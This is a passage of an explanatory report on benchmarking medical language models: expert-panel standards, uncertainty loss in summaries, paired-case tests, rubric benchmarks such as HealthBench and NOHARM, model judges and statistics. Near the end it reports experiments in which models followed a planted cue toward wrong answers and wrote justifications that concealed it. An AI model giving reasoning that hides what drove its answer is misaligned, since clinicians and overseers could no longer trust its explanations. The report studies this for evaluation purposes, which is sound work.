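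Comparing distributions uses all the votes, as panel credit does in a script concordance test. But it gives the perfect score to the model in the last row, which sends the same patient to hospital on some runs and not on others, and that inconsistency would be a fault in a doctor. The results also depend on the measure. On the ambiguous cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the closer matches on a measure that ignores the order of the levels, but the furthest of the 12 models on the one that counts how far the answers would have to move to match the votes. The distribution is a good standard for a model that predicts what experts would say, but a poor one for a model that advises a patient.

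The rubric checks whether an answer identifies the point the decision depends on and explains what follows from each view of it, which a patient or doctor could use. It is also the most expensive method and depends most on the grader's personal preferences. A model could pass by reciting both sides of every question, so the rubric needs some cases on which doctors agree, where such an answer fails. The rubric also shouldn't excuse a level that no physician would defend. If the model in the second row had chosen A, its good explanation wouldn't matter, since all five physicians thought the patient needed a doctor within two days.

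### Whether "possible" stays "possible"

Even well-described uncertainty is lost if the next document omits it. Suppose a radiologist writes in the woman's X-ray report that a clot "cannot be excluded", but the summary for the next shift lists only "pulmonary embolism". The next doctor may treat a 20% chance of a clot as near certainty and start the anticoagulant despite her ulcer.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested how often this happens. The study took 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 phrases that express how sure the writer was about a condition, using five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and under investigation. Three models then wrote a handoff summary of each document for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

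The models dropped about half or more of the conditions. They preserved the original certainty of only 34% to 46% of those they kept. Between 38% and 45% of the kept conditions became definite statements, while fewer than 3% became more uncertain. With instructions to preserve uncertainty, the best result was 63%, and rewriting for patients remained worse than summarizing for clinicians. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized certainty more reliably than it preserved it, correctly classifying the certainty of a phrase 78% of the time when that was its only task.

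These figures may overstate how much uncertainty the rewrites lose. A program found the original phrases using lists of 91 expressions, and two people with medical backgrounds judged it 82% accurate on a sample. If the rewrites were graded with the same lists, a rewrite for patients that says "we aren't sure whether you have pneumonia" could count as a definite statement. More than a third of the marked phrases also express no doubt, because they say that a condition is absent.

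Models can also understate urgency in conversation. On 527 AcuityBench cases where the physicians agreed on a single urgency level, the 12 models first picked a level and then answered the person in their own words, and GPT-4.1 judged how urgent each reply sounded. When the picked level and the reply differed, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7 understated the urgency in 7.1% of cases when it picked a lettered option and in 25.6% when it replied in its own words. In emergencies, replies often began with advice to call a doctor and only later mentioned the signs that call for the emergency department.

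## Testing whether decisions change with the patient's circumstances

The woman with the recent ulcer should wait for her scan, but a woman with the same 20% chance of a clot and no history of bleeding should get the anticoagulant now. An ordinary exam question describes only one of them, so it can't test whether a model would treat them differently.

Distance from care can also change the treatment threshold, by changing the benefit of the drug. Suppose the woman with the ulcer is in a rural clinic a day away from the nearest scanner, and one dose covers the whole day. The harm is still 6, but the dose now protects her for many more hours, so we raise the benefit from 9 to 27. The threshold falls from 40% to 6/(6 + 27), or about 18%. Her chance of a clot is still 20%, which is now above the threshold, so she should start the drug.

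Other circumstances change what the doctor can do. Pregnancy rules out some anticoagulants because they can harm the fetus, but others remain safe. Poor kidney function can be a reason to avoid the CT scan. A drug won't help the patient after she goes home if she can't afford it. A patient who fears another bleed more than a clot can also reasonably set a higher threshold than her doctor would.

### Pairs of patients who need different decisions

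A paired-case test presents two patients who differ in one detail that should change the decision, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. With the two women above, a model that always treats gets one case right, so it scores 50% if the examiner counts single cases and 0% if pairs. A model that always waits gets the same scores. A model that flips a coin for each patient averages 50% on single cases and 25% on pairs.

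If a model gets a share *a* of single cases right, its score on pairs is between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. It scores *a* if every pair with an error has two, and 2*a* − 1 if no pair has more than one. A model that gets 80% of single cases right could therefore get both cases right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

A model can pass a single pair with a crude rule such as "never give an anticoagulant to someone with an ulcer". The examiner can catch this by repeating the pair after a positive scan, when the chance of a clot is 67%. That is above both thresholds, so both women should now get the drug, and a model using the crude rule fails.

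The answer key is the hard part to write, because a panel has to agree on both answers before a pair can go into the test. The earlier example of two doctors who disagreed about the danger of a single dose would make a bad pair, since one doctor would treat both women. Requiring agreement favours obvious contrasts over the difficult decisions that doctors would most like help with.

The Israeli study of unnecessary tests came close to this design, since some of its scenarios added details that justified a test. The models seldom withheld necessary care and usually avoided unnecessary care, so they must usually have changed their advice when the details changed. But the study gives separate error rates for the two kinds of scenario, not how often a model got both versions of the same case right. The scenarios also came from published recommendations that were probably in the models' training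 data.

### Details that should make no difference

A model could also pass the ulcer pair by becoming cautious whenever the vignette mentions anything extra. To catch this, the test needs a control version with a new detail that should not affect the decision, such as the woman having had her appendix out at age 12.

| Model | No extra detail (treat) | Recent ulcer (wait) | Appendix removed in childhood (treat) |
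|---|---|---|---|
| Always treats | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Waits whenever there is extra history | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Takes account of bleeding risk | Right | Right | Right |

*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tests for anchoring, in which a model gives too much weight to how the patient speaks or lives and too little to the medical evidence. It uses 300 multiple-choice cases, each written in three patient voices. One patient might use medical terms, while another sounds unsure or talks about money problems and delays in getting care. The correct answer is the same in all three versions, so every case is a control in which the model's answer should not change.

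The best of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B, answered 56.3% of the questions correctly. Its results by case were:

| Answers to the three versions | Share of the 300 cases |
|---|---|
| All three right | 40.3% |
| Some right and some wrong | 32.0% |
| All three wrong, same answer | 17.0% |
| All three wrong, different answers | 10.7% |

The model would have been right on all three versions of 56% of the cases if the voice had never mattered, and about 18% if its errors on the three versions had been independent. Telling the model to ignore writing style and background unless clinically relevant reduced the share of mixed cases from 32.0% to 31.7%, a difference of one case.

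All three models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. Choudhury and Saha also relied on the dataset's answer key and had no physician check that the three versions were medically equivalent, even though money problems can be a good reason to choose a different treatment. A model undecided between two options may also switch after any rewording, even one that leaves the patient's social situation unchanged. Testing three rewordings in the same voice would have shown how many of the mixed cases came from this kind of switching.

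### Scoring an open decision against a rubric

In the tests above, the examiner has to reduce the decision to a choice such as treat or wait. A doctor's actual advice about the woman would be longer, perhaps to hold the anticoagulant, ask for an earlier scan, and start treatment at once if her blood pressure falls. Researchers grade such advice with a rubric, usually with points for each criterion.

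HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical test of this type. It has 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health professionals, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own rubric, and a model judge decides which criteria the reply meets. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria and that OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

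Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. The score for a reply is

(points for all the criteria it meets, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points available)

In one of their examples, a user writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

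| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of the clotting factor | +8 | No |

The reply earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%, which Ravichandran and colleagues raise to 0. It would have earned 17 points, or 68%, if it had opened with a sentence telling the user to call for help. The omission counts twice because the reply misses the 10 points for that advice and loses another 10 under the negative criterion. The treatment cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study had no such deductions.

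### How HealthBench tests for context and uncertainty

HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, and three of them bear directly on the patient's circumstances:

- *Context-seeking* conversations leave out an important detail, and the model should ask for it.
- *Responding under uncertainty* covers cases where the evidence is weak or the situation ambiguous. In one, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The reply earns points for hedging and for recommending professional advice.
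- *Global health* conversations take place in different parts of the world, where the common diseases and the available care differ.

Some criteria work like the controls described earlier. In an example about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level is falling, the reply gets 5 points for not asking for unnecessary information, so a model that always asks a question would lose those points. But the themes don't pair up conversations, so a model's score can't be used to tell whether changing one detail would have altered its advice.

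HealthBench also measures how bad a model's worst answer is. TechRound reports that the researchers asked a model each question 16 times and that the worst score could be a third lower than the average. This matters because a patient usually gets only one answer. If a model gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time, its average will look good, but the chance of at least one dangerous reply in 16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The worst of 16 is therefore a pessimistic measure, since 95 in 100 patients would still get a safe reply.

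### Scores on HealthBench and its professional edition

In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations. The full HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points, so the team left HealthBench out of its index.

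The team kept HealthBench Professional, a newer edition with 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. According to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, and OpenAI chose the conversations partly because they were difficult for its current models. The scores below include launch results from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and later results from Vellum, a software company.

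| Who or what answered | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | Vellum |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | Vellum |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | Vellum |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | The Decoder |

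The physicians' score is useful mainly for showing that 100 is not a realistic target. A low score on this test doesn't mean a model is worse than a doctor.

*InclusionMed* breaks down the professional scores of the ten models that ranked highest in its index. The median was 69.1 for communicating with patients and 55.5 for clinical decisions. All ten models did worse on planning treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (59.1). Treatment depends most on the patient's other illnesses and wishes, so this is some evidence that models are worse at context-dependent decisions, though the treatment conversations may be harder for other reasons.

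Of eight types of criterion, those about gathering or clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%, and those about adapting to the patient's context and resources had the highest, at 79.7%. However, the team counted only 27 criteria of the latter type among the 2,331 across all the tasks in the index, or about 1%, so a model could ignore distance, cost and local resources completely and its overall score would barely change.

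In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians reviewed 3,500 replies written by models or by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for missing context, or to fit its advice to local healthcare, less often than older models or the physicians who wrote replies. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product and gives no rates for these failures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

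### Five scenarios with 184 criteria

Ismail and colleagues built a much smaller test around difficult circumstances. Practising clinicians wrote five scenarios in their own specialties and drafted an ideal answer to each. The team split the ideal answers into 184 criteria and weighted each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed each rubric. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

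| Scenario | Criteria | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest during brain surgery on a patient lying face down | 62 | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Digoxin poisoning in a patient admitted with heart failure | 25 | 64% | 46% | 60% |
| Kidney injury and aspirin-type poisoning that look like pneumonia | 25 | 65% | 45% | 47% |
| Ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon | 30 | 45% | 57% | 42% |
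| Pre-eclampsia in a woman with severe asthma and twins | 42 | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Average | | 47% | 38% | 37% |

The aorta case shows how distance from care can reverse a decision. Doctors normally try to restart a heart that stops, but a patient with a ruptured aorta whose heart stops on the way to a distant surgeon will almost certainly die whatever the ambulance crew does. The rubric therefore requires a clear statement that the crew should not attempt resuscitation, which none of the three models gave.

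In the heart-failure case, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models missed this change and kept the diagnosis from admission.

Ismail and colleagues' main finding is that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, which they call an inversion of clinical priority. The claim depends on ten trivial criteria, most of which were probably requirements for style and following instructions, which the models almost always met. There is no inversion between weights 3 and 5. Gemini met 27% of the criteria with weight 3, 24% with weight 4, and 32% with weight 5.

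The low scores partly result from how the team chose the scenarios. It kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60%, so the results don't show how models do on difficult cases in general. The pre-eclampsia case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. In the other scenarios, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. No other doctors answered the scenarios, so there is no physician baseline.

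### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) focuses on what could happen to the patient if a doctor followed the advice exactly. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. The team changed details to protect patients' identities and added missing facts where specialists thought the case needed them.

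For each case, eight language models suggested good and bad actions. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug at a given dose. Three board-certified physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. An action with a score of 7 or more is appropriate, so leaving it out is an error of omission. An action with a score of 3 or less is inappropriate, so recommending it is an error of commission. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action that extreme rating.

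In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, involving her cancer specialist, and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended another infusion with protective drugs and a slower drip. Her doctors can take her wishes into account without agreeing to everything she asks for, and the allergist's opinion might give her a safer way to continue.

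In its revised 2026 results, the team reports severe potential harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The team also calculated the result of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with doing nothing, the worst system reduced the number of such cases by about a third and the best by more than nine-tenths. Doing nothing would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong recommendations.

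NOHARM's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, and omitting them could cause severe harm for one, moderate harm for another and mild harm for the other two, for a total weight of 34. A model that recommends all but the first covers three of the four actions but only 10/34 (29%) of the weight, while a model that recommends only the first covers 24/34 (71%). The overall score combines this coverage with a similar measure of how much of the advice was appropriate.

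The team tried many combinations of weights and chose one for which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable leaderboard, but the weights have no medical basis. They count one severe harm as equal to three moderate ones, though nobody judged these to be equally bad. The rates of severe harm don't depend on the weights, so they are easier to interpret than the overall score.

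The high share of omissions also calls for caution. The model judge that graded the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. The harm is potential, and it assumes that the doctor does only what the answer says. A doctor who received good advice with no mention of a routine blood test might order the test anyway.

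*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4, suggests that omissions depend on the subject as well as the model. GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.8 on nine scenarios about harm reduction and 0.7 on ten in a group called "Golden Hour". Claude Opus averaged 0.7 and 0.5 on the same two groups. Most of the scenarios had only one scored answer per model, so individual scores are noisy.

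### Irrelevant changes in the consultation cases

NOHARM includes 1,000 control variants. For each case, a language model proposed 20 changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, and specialists picked ten that would make the case read differently without altering the right advice. Every model did worse on these variants, but performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general models.

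Part of the decline comes from the way it was measured. The team plotted each system's worst score against the number of variants, and a worst score can only fall or stay the same as the team adds variants. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so ten identical copies of a case would also produce a declining curve. Comparing the systems is still useful because they all faced the same variants. To measure how much of the decline comes from irrelevant details, the team would have to plot the same curve for repeated answers to the original case.

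### Decisions over a whole hospital stay

A patient's circumstances also change during treatment. An anticoagulant that was right on Monday may be wrong on Wednesday if the patient starts to bleed. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 cases from English-language case reports. The model chooses a department, orders tests, makes a first diagnosis and plans treatment, then reassesses the patient at each later stage until discharge. The English cases have 5.1 stages on average.

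Averaged over eleven measures, GPT-5-mini scored 46.9% on the English cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.7%, while humans scored 87.5%. The models did worst on treatment, which was scored as the number of items in both the model's plan and the record, divided by the number in either. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.1% on final diagnoses, but its treatment plans overlapped with the record by 11.6% at first and 2.3% at later stages.

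Overlap is a harsh measure. Two good five-item plans that share three items have an overlap of only 3/7, or 43%. This harshness can't explain all of the gap. If the human average covers the same eleven measures, humans must have averaged at least 31% on the two treatment measures, even with perfect scores on the other nine.

Hou and colleagues removed patients who died and, from the English set, those who did not improve. This leaves out cases in which the right decision was to stop treatment, or in which the doctors should have done something different. The test uses the treatment in the remaining records as the standard. The later stages of each case also come from the record, so a bad plan from the model doesn't make the simulated patient worse.

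In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) also built a test, MR-Bench, from real hospital data. They report that even advanced models show a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions. They argue that exam questions often lack context that a clinical decision needs, and that results on open-ended tests such as HealthBench can vary with the judge.

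### Whose practice the rubric records

The main objection to rubrics is that they treat one group's habits as the right answer. Most of NOHARM's raters work in academic medical centres. Ismail and colleagues relied mainly on British and American guidance. InclusionMed's team could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its index, and 318 of those were set in the United States. *GAPS* (2025) makes the related criticism that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria didn't explain why one matters more than another.

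The pre-eclampsia scenario shows how this can affect a score. Labetalol is a standard drug for the dangerously high blood pressure of pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. All three models said that the patient should not have it. The rubric required them to call asthma a *relative* contraindication, a reason for caution that other considerations can outweigh, and Ismail and colleagues wanted the models to assess the asthma's severity before deciding. They support this with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay. However, more than four in five did not. Some of those women probably didn't need an intravenous drug, but many doctors may also have chosen a different one, as the models did.

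One reply is that other groups can write their own rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 cases based on Chinese clinical practice, each with 30 criteria that physicians selected. The total of 75,000 criteria is more than HealthBench has, so scale is no reason to use American rubrics everywhere. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from published guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion clear, but guidelines also differ between countries, and few give exact instructions for a patient with a suspected clot, an ulcer that bled two months ago and a three-hour wait for a scan.

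A rubric can also accept several answers. In NOHARM, raters could mark actions as equivalent alternatives, so a model that recommends one suitable antibiotic doesn't lose points for leaving out another. Specialists from different institutions reviewed the cases and made minor changes to 61% of them, such as adding an alternative or a missing detail. The labetalol criterion could likewise accept either a different drug or labetalol after an assessment of the asthma.

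Accepting more answers makes a rubric fairer but less able to detect a model that ignores the patient's circumstances. If "treat now" and "wait for the scan" are both acceptable for the woman with the ulcer, a model that ignores the ulcer gets full marks. Pairs of cases can help because doctors who disagree about a decision often agree on whether a detail should make them more or less willing to treat. One doctor might treat the woman at a 20% chance of a clot and another might wait, but the ulcer would make both more reluctant to give her the drug. An examiner could ask the model how likely a clot would have to be before it recommended the drug, once with the ulcer and once without. The required probability should be higher with the ulcer, whichever country's doctors wrote the test.

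## Grading open answers and making results reliable

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters. When a model writes its own answer, a person or another model has to decide whether the answer is right, and that grader can make mistakes. The reference answer can also be wrong.

Test designers accept this drawback partly because answer options help the model. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and repeated 71 physician-checked guideline questions without the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro got five fewer right, GPT-4.1 nine fewer and GPT-5.1 eleven fewer, drops of 7.0 to 15.5 percentage points. Some of the drop could come from the grading, since a grader may reject a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

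### What the grader compares the answer with

The reference standard is whatever the test counts as correct. McKinney and colleagues point out that standards vary widely in rigour, from diagnosis codes already in a patient's chart to the consensus of an expert panel. Four common standards would treat the woman with the suspected clot quite differently:

| Reference standard | What it records about her | How it can fail |
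|---|---|---|
| Textbook key | The diagnosis and plan that the case's author chose | Marks other defensible answers wrong |
| Expert panel | Perhaps three votes to wait and two to treat | Changes with the panel, and includes errors that doctors share |
| Discharge diagnosis | "Pulmonary embolism", if the scan found one | Depends on which tests the hospital ran |
| Later outcome | Whether she recovered, bled or died | Depends on luck and on everything else that happened to her |

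The discharge diagnosis is usually a good guide to what a patient had, because by then the hospital has most of the test results, but it can be wrong. If nobody orders a scan, the hospital may record a small clot as a strained muscle, and a model that suspected the clot is graded as wrong. Brodeur and colleagues reduced this problem in their emergency experiment by taking follow-up visits into account.

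Even a correct final diagnosis is a poor standard for grading a decision made before the diagnosis was known. For example, the patient with no special bleeding risk has a treatment threshold of 10%, so if her chance of a clot is 20%, the right decision is to treat her. But 80% of such patients turn out not to have a clot, and a grader who checked the decision against the final diagnosis would mark it wrong in all of those cases.

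Later outcomes have the same problem. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a review of AI agents in kidney medicine, notes that outcomes such as hospital admissions have many causes besides the AI system and often require long observation. It recommends using them to confirm other measures. If following a model's advice raised the rate of serious complications from 5% to 8%, a trial would need more than 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

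For decisions, the bigger problem may be having only one reference answer. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* argues that a grader should accept a decision that differs from the reference, but only if the reasoning fits the evidence, is safe and suits the patient's situation. This is sensible, but it means somebody also has to grade the reasoning.

### Raw agreement and kappa

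Researchers usually check their grading by having two people grade the same answers and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly all the answers deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave out their usual mix of grades at random. For emergency cases, Mehandru and colleagues used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when the two grades are close but not the same.

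When two physicians graded o1-preview's choice of the next test for Brodeur and colleagues, they agreed on 86% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.28. The two figures are compatible because the physicians approved almost everything. To simplify, suppose that each physician could only approve or reject a choice, and that each approved 89 out of 100:

| | Physician B approves | Physician B rejects |
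|---|---|---|
| Physician A approves | 82 | 7 |
| Physician A rejects | 7 | 4 |

The two graders agree on 86 of 100 choices. If each assigned grades at random in the same 89% to 11% mix, they would be expected to agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or 80.42%, of choices. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042), which is 0.28.

Physician B rejected only four of the 11 choices that physician A rejected. The physicians approved about the same share overall, so it's fairly safe to say they usually found the model's choice acceptable. Their grades are much less useful for finding the bad choices, which matter most to a hospital.

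### How well model judges agree with physicians

Human grading is slow. Experts took about 62 hours to grade the written explanations for the 500-question benchmark in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini did it in 52 minutes for 80 cents.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench answers, with physicians on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts about as well as they matched each other, and it did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. This is good evidence that it grades those 34 criteria reliably, but nearly all of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria each apply to only one conversation, and the comparison didn't cover them.

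Nori and colleagues checked the judge for their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark on 56 diagnoses from Microsoft's system and 56 from doctors. Kappa between the judge and in-house physicians was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. There were five disagreements in total, and the kappas are consistent with three on the system's diagnoses and two on the doctors', which would make raw agreement about 95% and 96%. The gap in kappa therefore doesn't show that the judge was much worse at grading the system. The system was right so often that chance agreement was about 82%, compared with 73% for the doctors, and higher chance agreement lowers kappa. One more disagreement on the system's diagnoses would have lowered the 0.70 to about 0.63.

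In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. This is also reassuring, because the judge and the best version of the system both used OpenAI's o3, so one might have expected the judge to be too generous.

McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different family than the models it grades, because judges can be strongly biased toward their own family's output. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points on one medical chat benchmark. That is four times the gap between the two best scores reported for HealthBench Professional.

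NPCBench had a harder grading task, with 1,726 criteria across 103 open consultations. Of these criteria, 1,069 describe what a good answer should include and 657 describe errors. Answers lose two points for a major error and one for a minor error. The benchmark's main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with physicians 70.5% of the time in the larger of the team's audits. If the judge and the physicians each marked half of the criteria as met, this agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.41.

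Wang and colleagues also found that their judges were better either at recognizing met criteria or at rejecting unmet ones. This imbalance can badly distort the measured rate of a rare error. Suppose 10 of 100 replies contain a major error, and a judge catches six of them but also flags nine of the 90 sound replies. The measured error rate will be 15% instead of 10%, and most of the flags will be wrong. The main judge found major errors in 14.6% of GPT-5.1's replies, but the real rate could be higher or lower.

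### Grading the written reasoning

An answer can be right for the wrong reason, so some researchers grade the explanation too. For MedThink-Bench, the benchmark that took 62 hours to grade, ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for each of the 500 questions. Twelve models then explained their answers. Experts graded the explanations, and so did GPT-4o-mini, once with the experts' steps in front of it and once without:

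| Grader | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Correlation with expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 | 0.759 | |
| Judge with the experts' steps | 0.482 | 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without the steps | 0.823 | 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the steps, the judge gave every model a high mark, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. With the steps, it could check whether each one appeared in the explanation, which is much easier than judging the medical content. The scores still depended on the choice of judge. Large judges scored Llama 3.3 70B's explanations between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama models scored the same explanations between 0.704 and 0.891.

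MedGemma-27B, a medium-sized medical model, scored higher than o3 on this test. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models can be better at medical reasoning. But o3 could also have scored lower because it wrote shorter explanations, since omitted steps can't earn credit. A model may also lose marks for taking another valid route to the answer.

Agha and colleagues want researchers to be able to reuse their tool, REACT-AI, across studies. It scores an explanation on 13 subdomains and describes what each score looks like, so that graders don't have to rely on a general impression. Grading one response takes an expert 15 to 20 minutes, so the 3,600 responses in the main phase would take at least 900 hours. The team therefore plans to use model judges if the models first pass a test against human graders.

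To pass, the judges must reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. The intraclass correlation measures whether two graders give the same scores. An ordinary correlation measures only whether their scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scored every answer one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts. The kappa requirement is demanding, because seven clinicians using the original REACT scale on simulated patients reached only 0.56 among themselves. The study had no results as of June 2026, and the team expects them in winter 2027.

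*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) proposes scoring answers from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about the order of events, uncertainty, safety and communication. Graders also flag errors that could endanger the patient, so that a good average score doesn't hide a dangerous mistake. The rubric needs separate criteria for each case, because graders can't learn from a general scale that the woman's ulcer matters. Nobody has yet tested whether two graders would give the same scores.

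Both teams grade only what the model writes, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. McKinney and colleagues describe two experiments on this. In one, researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same. In the other, they planted a cue that favoured a wrong answer, and the models often chose that answer and wrote a justification that didn't mention the cue.

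A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If a model writes that the knee operation made it suspect a clot, the examiner can delete the operation and ask for the probability again. If it stays at 20%, the operation probably had little effect on the estimate. Jiang and colleagues say that testing this needs a separate experiment, which their rubric doesn't attempt. A good explanation is still useful to a doctor, who can check each step against the patient, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle the next patient.

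### How many cases a test needs

Even with perfect grading, a score from a small test is imprecise. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 of Bedi and colleagues' 68 altered questions correctly, or 83.8%. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so its true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 93%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. At a score of 95%, the margin on MedQA's 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points.

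The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of several questions about one patient. A model that mistakes the woman's clot for an infection will probably also order the wrong test and choose the wrong treatment. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent questions the test is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per case, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a case. If ρ is 0, the answers are independent, and if it is 1, the model answers the questions in each case either all correctly or all incorrectly.

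Rao and colleagues asked 258 questions about 29 vignettes, or about 8.9 per vignette. If answers about the same vignette have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (8.9 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.37, so the 258 questions give about as much information as 77 independent ones. For a model with 85% accuracy, this widens the 95% margin of error from 4.4 points to 8.0. Comparisons between models are more precise because all 21 were tested on the same vignettes.

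Adding more questions to the same vignettes would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3, 29 vignettes can never give more information than about 97 independent questions (29 / 0.3). Running each vignette three times averages out some of the model's randomness, but the study's 16,254 replies still come from 29 cases.

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicted their performance on the next. For example, a doctor who handles chest pain well may handle a rash badly. Medical exam designers responded by replacing a few long cases with many short ones.

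Models' scores vary in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 12% and 65% on Ismail and colleagues' five difficult scenarios. If we treat the five as a random sample of such scenarios, its average of 47% has a margin of error of about 27 points, even though the rubrics contain 184 criteria. REACT-AI will have 100 vignettes for comparing models with each other, but only five for comparing them with doctors and students.

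### Fair comparisons with doctors

A physician baseline depends on how much time the doctors had, what they could look up and whether the cases were in their specialty. The conditions in the studies so far varied a great deal:

| Test | Doctors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark | 21 generalists | Rare and difficult cases, no outside sources, about 12 minutes per case |
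| mARC-QA | 5 physicians | 100 questions in at most two hours |
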